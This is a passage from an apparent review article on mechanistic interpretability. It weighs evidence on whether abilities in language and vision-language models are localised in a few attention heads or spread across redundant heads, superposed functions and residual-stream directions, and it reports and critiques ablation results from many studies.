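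For Qwen3-VL-8B, they removed the top 5 per cent of heads, or 58, and compared this with two random controls. These are the results on the pasted-image task:

| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| 58 random heads | 35.7 |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones | 22.8 |
| 58 selected heads | 0.0 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than other heads in the same layers. But removing 58 of those other heads still lowered performance by 32 points, so comparing the selected heads with heads from anywhere in the model exaggerates their importance.

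In a more precise test, Li and colleagues left the 58 heads in place and blocked only their attention from the question and answer positions to the evidence. Accuracy fell from 100 to 20.6 per cent when the evidence was text and from 55 per cent to zero when it was an image. This result is the study's best support for the claim that these heads carry the evidence, because the test left the rest of their attention intact.

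Removing the heads also lowered scores on realistic documents. The score on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents, fell from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent, and the score on SlideVQA, which uses presentation slides, fell from 71.2 to 8.9. Removing random heads lowered the scores to 32.2 and 52.6. According to the abstract, the drops came from removing the top 5 per cent of heads, but this experiment removed every head in the top 5 per cent on any of the four needle tasks, which could be up to 232 heads. The larger number probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because removing only the 58 heads for pasted images lowered the MMLongBench-Doc score to 10.0.

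On four benchmarks of visual reasoning and mathematics, removing the combined set lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 when it wrote out its reasoning. In one example, the model said a question about a gas turbine did not give enough information. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model losing access to the diagram, but the question's text gave the pressures, temperatures and flow rate, so the model may have lost access to the written evidence as well.

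Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, use a similar score without the subtraction. They define context-aware retrieval (CoRe) heads as those with the most attention from the question to the relevant part of a photograph, video or document. They examine LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

Removing five CoRe heads from Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its accuracy on MMLongBench, a broader long-context benchmark, from 45.3 to 27.0. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 16.4 to 10.6. With 30 heads removed, both models scored below 7. Removing the lowest-scoring heads did little harm, less than removing random heads. The paper's abstract describes the experiment as removing the "top 5%", but five heads are 0.4 per cent of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-4B, and 30 are 2.6 per cent.

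Sun and colleagues also tested how many heads need to read distant tokens. While the model processed its prompt, they kept full attention in the top CoRe heads and restricted the others to nearby tokens. On questions about long videos, Qwen3-VL-8B normally averaged 65.8. It averaged 62.8 with full attention in 1.7 per cent of heads and 65.6 with 8.7 per cent. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 68.7 with 4.9 per cent, compared with 69.4 normally.

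They did not retrain the models, so the results are better evidence of how the original models work than RTPurbo's are. But the main comparison has no version that gives full attention to randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much the choice of heads mattered.

### Heads for counting and for concepts

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces a written count from a picture of dots. They used resample ablation with pairs of pictures that had similar layouts but different numbers of dots, such as three and five.

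They first swapped the residual stream at whole groups of tokens. Before about layer 15, inserting the image tokens from the five-dot picture could change the answer from three to five. After that, the influence of the image tokens fell quickly, while that of the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. The count therefore seems to move from the image to the position where the model answers, mostly between layers 15 and 22. The Visual Retrieval Heads in the same model are in roughly the same layers, and removing them lowered its score on a counting benchmark from 83.9 to 61.5.

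Che and colleagues then swapped one head's output at a time and measured how much the balance between the two answers' logits shifted. The shift exceeded 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads (5.5 per cent). To see what these heads contribute, they converted each head's output into the words it would make more likely. They describe early heads that carry colour and shape, middle heads that turn visual information into number concepts, and late heads that gather the count. Two other late heads seem to register whether the object is present and how hard it is to count.

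Che and colleagues acknowledge that backup heads make it impractical to map the complete circuit, so the 43 heads are best treated as those with the clearest individual effects.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) also relates heads' outputs to words, but starts with a concept such as colour. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method compares each head's outputs with the rows of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits and has one row per token. An algorithm called matching pursuit picks the row that best explains the outputs, subtracts its contribution, and repeats. A head scores highly for colour if the rows for colour words explain much of its output.

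Editing about 1 per cent of heads chosen this way was enough to suppress or strengthen a concept in a model's output. This doesn't show that those heads recognise the concept in the picture, and the method could miss a head that passes on visual information in a form that only later layers turn into words.

### Naming an object and locating it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared how InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 list the objects in a picture with how they give a bounding box for one object in the same picture. To rule out guessing from the background, they kept only the 2,248 objects that every model named in the original picture but failed to name after software had painted the object out.

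Both tasks depended on the object's own image tokens. When the researchers replaced these with an average image token, InternVL's naming accuracy fell from 83.3 to 33.2 per cent and its localisation score from 72.6 to 11.3. When they copied some of the object's tokens into the surrounding squares, the predicted box grew to match. They conclude that the object's tokens form a "container" whose outline determines the box, largely regardless of how the tokens inside are arranged.

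Their shuffling test supports this for LLaVA but much less for InternVL. Shuffling the tokens inside the object left LLaVA-7B's localisation score at 35.3 but nearly halved InternVL's, from 72.6 to 37.7, a drop the paper describes as slight.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then used interventions to find the heads with the greatest effect on each task. Very few heads had a large effect on either task, and although the tasks shared some early processing, the most important heads for naming and locating were largely different. Removing the heads that were critical for naming also harmed localisation, which is evidence against two fully separate modules. The researchers infer that the model identifies the object before working out where it is.

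Little overlap between two lists of heads therefore doesn't establish that the two abilities are independent. If naming and locating were separate modules, losing either one should leave the other intact, but locating was impaired when naming was lost. Similarly, arithmetic in Llama models needs both the number-fetching heads and the feed-forward networks.

The sequence is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The naming heads might supply visual information for many tasks, as Visual Retrieval Heads seem to. Removing them would then harm localisation even if the model did not need to name the object first. Testing the model without these heads on a task that requires no object name, such as judging the brightness of a picture, would help separate the two explanations.

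### What counts as a visual head

These studies use similar names for heads that they select in quite different ways:

| Type of head | What gives a head a high score | Where researchers measure it | Number selected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation heads | attention that forms one compact cluster in the image | last token of the phrase | 3 |
| Visual Retrieval Heads | attention inside the object's true box | answer tokens | 20 |
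| Multimodal retrieval heads | extra attention to the evidence when the question is real | question tokens | top 5 per cent |
| CoRe heads | attention to the relevant region | question tokens | 5 to 30 in the removal tests |
| Counting heads | a change in the answer when the head's output is swapped | the answer's logits | 43 |
| Head Pursuit's concept heads | output that matches words for the concept | head outputs | about 1 per cent |

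Even a small change to the definition can produce a different group of heads. Sun and colleagues also ranked heads by their attention to the whole image, and found that the high-scoring heads were far more numerous and spread over many more layers than the CoRe heads.

Few papers report how much the heads they identify overlap with those found by other methods. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for two definitions in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. They gave four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models five or six photographs separated by unrelated text, and asked about the photograph that contained, for example, a zebra. "Pointer" heads give the right photograph the most attention when the model reads the word "zebra" for the last time. "Writer" heads produce output from which a small trained probe network can pick the right photograph out of 1,200.

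The top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers had only 35 to 47 heads in common, though this was more than the nine or so expected by chance. The researchers then removed heads while the models answered yes-or-no questions about one photograph among many. Removing heads that were on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only writers lowered it about as much as removing random heads, which is further evidence that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The effect of removing heads that were only pointers varied between models.

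Many of the writer-only heads seem to get information about the target photograph from other tokens that apparently already contain it. When Park, Yu and colleagues subtracted everything these heads had read directly from the photograph, the trained networks kept roughly half of their accuracy.

Different methods also seem to identify some of the same heads as the strongest. Head 10 in layer 21 was the best pointer in all four models, and it found the right one of ten photographs 79 to 84 per cent of the time. If the papers number heads in the same way, this head also ranks second among the Visual Retrieval Heads listed for Qwen3-VL-8B and third among those for InternVL3.5-8B.

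Many of these heads may not be specifically visual. In the study by Li and colleagues, the top heads for finding text and for finding images overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The overlap rose to 79 per cent between ordinary text and pictures of text, so the content to be found mattered more than whether it was presented as an image. Many of the heads also predate any training on images. Of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already among the top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B.

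Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, found the same pattern with sound. They inserted a six-digit number into a video, either spoken or shown on screen, and tested eight models that accept both audio and video. Between 69 and 83 per cent of the top heads were the same for both versions.

A further experiment compared 14 heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers with 14 heads selected for finding natural images. Removing the shared heads lowered accuracy on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, by 22.3 points more than removing random heads from the same layers. For the natural-image heads, the extra loss was 2.5 points. Across eight visual benchmarks and two models, removing the shared heads did more damage in 15 of 16 comparisons.

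## The case for distributed computation: redundant and compensating heads

Researchers who think abilities are distributed across many heads accept that some heads stand out, but argue that these high-scoring heads are only part of a larger group contributing to the same ability. If so, a search that removes heads one at a time would find too few of them, because the remaining heads compensate for each removal.

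In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) study how models name objects in pictures and argue that the computation is distributed across heads. They connect this to attention head superposition, the idea that a model with limited capacity implements a function across several heads instead of reserving one for it.

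### How a model makes up for missing heads

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, so the model learns nothing new. The best-known case is the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When a researcher removes them, several things can follow:

1. The later layers receive a residual stream that lacks the name movers' support for "Mary".
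2. Copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. With less support for "Mary" to react to, they lower it less.
3. Other heads, the backup name movers, contribute more to "Mary" than they did before.
4. Just before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the removal has made the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

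In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that, on their prompts for this task, the intact model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

Wang and colleagues had already seen both the backup heads and the weaker suppression in 2022. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the later findings. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensated for one another, which they named the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the final rescaling and partly to a few neurons that normally oppose a head and do so less when it is missing. They concluded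 that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measure how much each mechanism restores:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is what the removed heads used to add directly to the margin between the two names, and the harm is how far the margin falls when they are removed. Release is the effect of weaker suppression, backup is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward networks, and normalisation is the effect of the rescaling. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, self-repair restored 0.97 logits. Backup accounted for 0.51 of this and release for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

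An ordinary ablation score measures only the harm to the model's output, so it can badly understate what a head does. In one test on Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues degraded ten heads by storing their weights at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output margin fell by only 0.54, less than a third as much.

### Whether backup heads are idle beforehand

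A backup head may be impossible to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup and an irrelevant head can look identical to any method that scores heads individually without removing others first. Their own method therefore scores each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

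A head scores about zero on this measure if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions. The method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Removing other trios of heads, which did similar damage, lowered the 94 per cent figure to about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers and not to damage in general.

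Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that a model keeps spare parts in reserve. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened and eventually reversed the signal from those neurons, and measured how the contribution of later components changed. For moderate changes it followed a straight line:

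contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Own is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is the slope of the component's response to the signal. A negative slope means that the component opposes the signal. Of 81 components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name task also fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The paper concludes that ablating the signal removes opposition that was already present in the intact model.

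The two accounts may describe the same heads. If a head's own contribution is 1 and its γ is −1, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, so it looks like an inactive backup even though its rule of behaviour hasn't changed. The joint removals suggest that the backup name movers are like this. Removing them along with the name movers did extra damage, but it should have helped the model if they only opposed the name movers. They evidently make some contribution of their own towards the right name, which matters more for localisation than whether they were inactive beforehand.

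### Naming an object with no decisive head

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for distributed computation in vision-language models. They tested ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families on 200 photographs, each with one main object that the model had to name in a single word. To ablate a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs, leaving those for the text tokens unchanged. This isolates the head's role in carrying information from the image.

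Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In 80 per cent of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit difference. Kim and colleagues therefore used a method they call head attribution. For each photograph, they ablated a random 75 per cent of the heads, recorded the logit of the right answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. They scaled the logit to be 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none ablated. They then fitted a linear model to estimate each head's contribution, much as Bair and colleagues did in their search for mathematics heads.

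The mathematics search rarely switched off a head and its backup together. When 75 per cent of heads are ablated, any two are off together in more than half of the runs, so the effect of a head that has a backup can be detected. On held-out runs, the linear model explained between 77 and 92 per cent of the variance in the logit, depending on the vision-language model.

Kim and colleagues then counted how many top-ranked heads they had to keep for the logit to exceed 0.8 (faithfulness) and how many they had to remove for it to fall below 0.2 (completeness). Removal took far more heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ranking heads by head attribution met either target with fewer heads than ranking them by single-head effects, by attention to the image or at random.

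The gap between the two counts is evidence of redundancy. If every head added a fixed amount, a set that gave 0.8 on its own would leave 0.2 when removed, and the two counts would be about the same. Suppose instead that ten heads can each supply 0.2, but the total cannot exceed 1. Keeping four heads gives 0.8, but reducing the total to 0.2 requires removing nine. Removing any single head leaves the total at 1. With three quarters of the heads off, only two or three remain, so each extra head adds its full 0.2 and a linear model fits well. This toy case reproduces the weak single-head effects, the good linear fit and the gap, although real heads are surely less uniform.

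A head's attention to the image was a poor guide to its contribution. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Kim and colleagues measured attention to the whole image, averaged over every text token. Park, Choi and colleagues instead scored attention to the right object while the model was answering, so the success of Visual Retrieval Heads is consistent with this result.

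That average probably dilutes the relevant signal. When they blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time, it had much effect only at the last few tokens before the answer, and almost none at the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting only those last tokens receive image information preserved 98 per cent of the logit that the most important heads produced. Attention was a better guide to which parts of the picture mattered. When they weighted attention towards the heads and text tokens that mattered, the attention an image token received correlated at 0.70 with its contribution in the same model.

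Naming one obvious object is a very simple task, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to reasoning or to locating objects.

### The heads around the induction heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of cooperating heads using only a model's weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated how well what the earlier head writes to the residual stream matches what the later head reads from it:

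C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's write matrix, R is the later head's read matrix, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head can read nothing that the earlier one writes, and reaches 1 only if both use a single, shared direction. Wang linked the pairs with unusually high C and used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities with more internal links than chance would produce. One community in GPT-2 small had 30 heads, including all five with the clearest induction pattern.

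Wang tested the communities by giving the models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang measured copying by how much lower the prediction error was on the copy than on the original tokens. The table shows the percentage of this difference that mean ablation removed.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads removed | Rest of community removed | Whole community removed | Same number of random outside heads removed |
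|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

In a sixth model, GPT-Neo, removing the five heads destroyed 63.7 per cent, but random removals did similar damage there.

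The five clearest induction heads never accounted for all of the copying, and in two models they hardly mattered. Wang attributes the difference to redundant heads in the surrounding community. Results from GPT-2 small support this explanation. Removing the head that best supplies information about the preceding token destroyed 1.9 per cent of the copying, and removing the 24 other non-induction heads in the community destroyed 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent. Several heads can probably supply the information that induction heads need, so most of the copying is lost only when nearly all of them are removed.

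But the heads in the community aren't interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, the losses from separately removing the five induction heads and the other 25 add up to 133.7 per cent, more than the 94.7 per cent lost when all 30 are removed. One would expect this if the two sets performed successive steps, since breaking either step stops the copying. A large joint effect therefore reflects both redundancy and ordinary dependence between layers.

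The GPT-2-large result is also less informative than it looks, because removing its community damaged much more than the model's ability to copy. Prediction error on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, so the model gave the correct token roughly 120 times less probability. In GPT-2 small the rise was only 0.51 nats.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that restored heads after removing them. The researchers first found 54 sets of heads whose removal produced a chosen impairment. The models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly with a whole set missing, 5.5 with the most helpful of the tested heads restored, and 8 with all of them restored. Restoring one head rarely repaired the damage, so the impairment usually depended on several of the missing heads.

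If different groups of components can do the same job, the explanation a researcher finds may not be the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves this for connections between components. If two sets of connections overlap little but contribute nearly the same thing to a task, a researcher can keep either set and preserve the model's accuracy. The proof assumes that such sets exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

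### How redundancy changes with model size

Larger models have more heads, so we might expect them to have more redundancy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Rivière and Trott examined how two Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' vectors for the same word in 504 pairs of sentences with people's ratings of how related the two uses were. The vectors explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52 per cent for the 410-million-parameter one.

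They then selected heads that attended from the ambiguous word to the clarifying one, and set their query and key weights to zero, which stopped the heads from attending selectively. In the small model, disabling two such heads, alone or together, lowered the explained variation by about three percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling six lowered it by only about 0.1 points on average across layers, and had no detectable effect at the layer that performed best.

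The larger model's heads looked more specialised. Several still attended to the clarifying word when other words separated it from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Rivière and Trott suggest that head functions overlap more in the larger model, which has 16 times as many heads.

Their comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Two heads are 8 per cent of the small model's 24, while six are under 2 per cent of the larger model's 384. The heads disabled in the small model were also in its best-performing layer. Those in the larger model were in layers 1 to 6, while its best layer was layer 24, which left many layers in between to compensate. Still, the difference in shares alone cannot explain a thirtyfold difference in effect.

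Gupta and colleagues found the opposite trend for self-repair. They removed heads from six Pythia models until each had a deficit of about 0.8 logits on a version of the Mary and John task, so that the initial damage was similar across models. They then repeated the test while holding the main backup heads at their normal output, so those heads could not compensate. A negative number means the margin grew.

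| Pythia model | Deficit | Actual fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held fixed | Backup heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 34 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the two largest repaired about a third. In a separate comparison that removed ten heads from each model, the share repaired fell from about 80 per cent in the smallest model to 29 per cent in the largest, although the initial damage in this comparison varied between models.

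Weaker suppression explains much of the repair in the 410M model, where copy-suppression heads normally lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. But it doesn't explain the whole trend, because it contributed almost nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other attention heads did nearly all the repair.

Larger models still have backups. Holding 34 heads fixed in the 12B model increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over more heads may include changes that cancel one another, but they haven't tested this. All of their prompts came from 30 templates for one task, so the trend may differ for other abilities.

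These findings are hard to combine into one rule because they come from different measurements. The number of heads that respond to damage can grow while their combined repair shrinks. The widening gap that Kim and colleagues found is in the number of heads, and it could grow in a larger model even if the proportion stayed the same. The somewhat stronger localisation that Bair and colleagues reported in larger models is also compatible with weaker self-repair, since a search that removes one head at a time finds heads more easily when the model does not compensate for their loss.

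### The localist reply

Defenders of localisation can accept most of this evidence, because a large group of heads can still be a small share of the model. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small make up less than 8 per cent of its heads. The community that Wang removed from GPT-2-medium contains 12 per cent of that model's heads, and removing the same number of heads from elsewhere destroyed only 2 per cent of the copying. Wang also found that deleting two directions in the residual stream stopped most copying, so an ability shared by many heads can still depend on a few directions.

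Heads don't look equally important under joint ablation either. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so an equal share of the output would be about 0.1 per cent. A head responsible for 4 per cent would fall below the 5 per cent threshold used by Kim and colleagues but still contribute about 40 times the average. The attribution scores they reported varied greatly between heads, and some heads were important for most photographs.

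A model can also have only a few backup heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could still locate most objects without its top five Visual Retrieval Heads but very few without its top ten, so most of its redundancy lay within ten of its 784 heads.

Another way to look for redundancy is to remove everything a search has found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test on the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers removed the connections they had identified in four models and reran the same procedure on what was left. The second search recovered almost none of the ability in any model. They acknowledge that it could have missed a backup spread over many more connections, the kind supporters of distributed computation would expect.

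The reply is least convincing for Pythia-2.8B, where the community is 43 per cent of all heads. In one control, Wang removed 443 heads, only 222 of them from the community, and still destroyed 90.5 per cent of the copying. Copying may therefore depend on a much smaller set of heads inside the community, or the model may fail once it loses enough of a large shared group. Removing progressively larger random parts of the community would help distinguish these possibilities.

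## Whether the head is the right unit of analysis

Some researchers doubt that heads are the right unit for analysing a model's abilities. On their view, a function occupies a direction in the residual stream, or a subspace of a few directions, and several heads may each handle part of it while also handling parts of other functions. Counting heads would then not show how widely an ability is spread, even if every ablation were accurate.

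### Three functions in two heads

Attention-head superposition, in which heads share functions like this, would let a model fit in more functions than it has heads. Suppose a model has two heads and must complete years, close brackets and name capital cities. The table shows what each head adds to the logits:

| Function | Head A adds | Head B adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a year | 2 to the right digits | nothing | right digits win |
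| Close a bracket | nothing | 2 to the bracket | bracket wins |
| Name the capital of France | 1 to "Paris", 1 to "spoon" | 1 to "Paris", 1 to "Tuesday" | "Paris" wins by 2 to 1 |

Each head raises the right answer together with an unrelated word, so neither looks like a capital-city head. Only the sum of their outputs singles out "Paris". This does little harm to the model's predictions if it rarely has to name a capital and complete a year at the same token.

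Ablation would show that the model needs head A to complete years, another head to complete brackets, and both to complete capital cities, so each head would appear to have two roles. Head A would look unspecific because removing it stops the model completing years and makes it score "Paris" and "Tuesday" equally. If a researcher could delete only the part of head A that completes years, the model could still complete capital cities.

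*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, also gives a theoretical example in which two heads perform three tasks. It set out to find superposed heads in real models but left clear examples to future work.

### Anthropic's search for a real case

Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought in 2023 that they had found superposed heads in a toy model, but later decided that the example did not quite qualify. For a second toy model, they generated data from five artificial attention heads and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce their combined output. Such toy models show that superposition is possible, but not that it occurs in language models.

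In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for one layer of an 18-layer language model. The replacement was made of 100,000 learned features that move information between tokens, and each feature could use any weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they tied each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

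A further comparison suggested that functions also cross layers. A set of features learned from two layers together needed about half as many active features as two sets learned separately. Jermyn and colleagues became more confident in superposition but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The evidence is also indirect, since a replacement that can mix heads freely has more ways to fit the data, which alone could explain some of its advantage.

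Other studies have found functions that several heads share. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention layers into learned units and found that about 25 per cent of these were spread across several heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that three heads in one layer each contributed substantially to a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". In a small model, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found heads that gave the correct token only about 80 per cent of their attention. The whole model often got worse when one of these heads was forced to concentrate its attention more, which suggests that the heads had adjusted to one another.

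Anthropic's most recent detailed statement is more cautious. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that some functions are spread across heads but report "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They require that the behaviour be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together, which excludes a group of heads that each do an understandable part of a task. Anthropic may not settle the matter soon, because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved away from breaking models down into components and towards more immediate safety work.

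### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues found a clear case of one head doing unrelated things. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job.

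An attention head can do several jobs without superposition because its output has many dimensions. It can write each result in a different direction, and later components can tell them apart. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) recently argued that single neurons mostly have one job, but their evidence doesn't cover heads.

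Estimates of how many heads have several functions depend on what counts as a function. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90 per cent of heads in GPT-2 small have several, while Jiang and colleagues found that 18 per cent of their selected heads did. Jiang and colleagues used only eight broad functions, so a head that did many different things within one of them would count as having a single function.

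A head can also do a single job that is broader than its name suggests. Researchers had found another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to mention again, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one behaviour.

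### Separating a head's jobs with singular vectors

If a head writes or reads different things in different directions, a researcher might be able to switch off one job and leave the rest. One way to find the directions is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts ranked by size. Applied to the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, it turns the head's attention score into a sum:

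score = σ₁(r·u₁)(s·v₁) + σ₂(r·u₂)(s·v₂) + …

Here r is the residual stream at the current token and s is the stream at the token the head might read. The directions u and v are the singular vectors, and σ is the strength of each pair. Each term works like a rule, so the first makes the head attend more to the other token if the current token contains u₁ and the other contains v₁.

Suppose the line-width head had one term of strength 5 that linked the parts of a year and another of strength 3 that linked the parts of a word. Setting the first strength to zero would stop the head from linking "776" to "1", but not from linking "ability" to "interpret". Nobody has reported doing this to that head. However, a 2025 study led by Ahmad found that a single head can perform several independent computations, and that intervening along individual singular directions can activate or suppress them.

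There is no obvious reason for singular vectors to match anything meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether they do, using a toy model that stored 100 features in 50 dimensions. They trained a head to attend whenever one of 20 chosen pairs of features was present. After training, the singular vectors matched the features in those pairs, and their strengths followed the pairs' importance.

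They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. In GPT-2 and Pythia, whose true features are unknown, they found evidence for the prediction that only a few terms of the sum should explain a head's attention to a given token. The method should work less well for a head whose features overlap a lot, because singular vectors are always at right angles.

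### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang, who grouped heads into communities, also looked for directions in the residual stream that all heads share. The method scores each direction by how strongly it is used by the query, key, value and output matrices of every head and by the model's input and output matrices. From the ten highest-scoring directions, Wang chose the two that carried the most information about a token's position relative to information about its identity, because induction depends on position.

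Wang then deleted both directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final logits:

x → x − VVᵀx

The columns of V are the two directions, so the formula removes whatever part of x lies along them and leaves the rest alone. The test was the same as for the communities, copying a string of random tokens. For comparison, Wang also deleted the two directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of copying lost, with the rise in prediction error on ordinary text, in nats, in brackets:

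| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variation | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 (+1.6) | 87.4 (+7.0) | 0.2 (+0.1) |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5 (+3.4) | 88.5 (+7.7) | 1.3 (+0.1) |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8 (+1.3) | 86.6 (+3.4) | 0.1 (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8 (+8.1) | 42.0 (+3.8) | 3.0 (+0.2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 (+9.7) | 78.0 (+7.2) | 0.2 (+0.0) |
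| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 (+8.6) | 84.5 (+8.2) | 0.2 (+0.0) |

Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo, because deleting random directions already destroyed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying.

The loss of copying is striking because only two directions were deleted from Pythia-6.9B's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions. But these results don't show that the two directions are specific to induction, because deleting them seems to have broken nearly everything in the Pythia models. A model that gave each of about 50,000 tokens the same probability would have an error of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 or 9 nats leaves little ability to predict text.

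The GPT-2 results are more informative, and they show that directions were not consistently a more precise target than heads. In GPT-2 large, deleting the two directions raised the error on ordinary prediction by 1.3 nats, compared with 4.8 for removing the 184-head community. In GPT-2 small, removing 30 heads raised it by only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 for deleting the two directions, and destroyed slightly more of the copying.

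Even if deleting the two directions impaired only induction, this would not show that they perform it. They may carry positional information that induction heads need. Deleting them would then stop the heads from working, but the heads would still be the explanation for induction.

### Heads compared with random groups of dimensions

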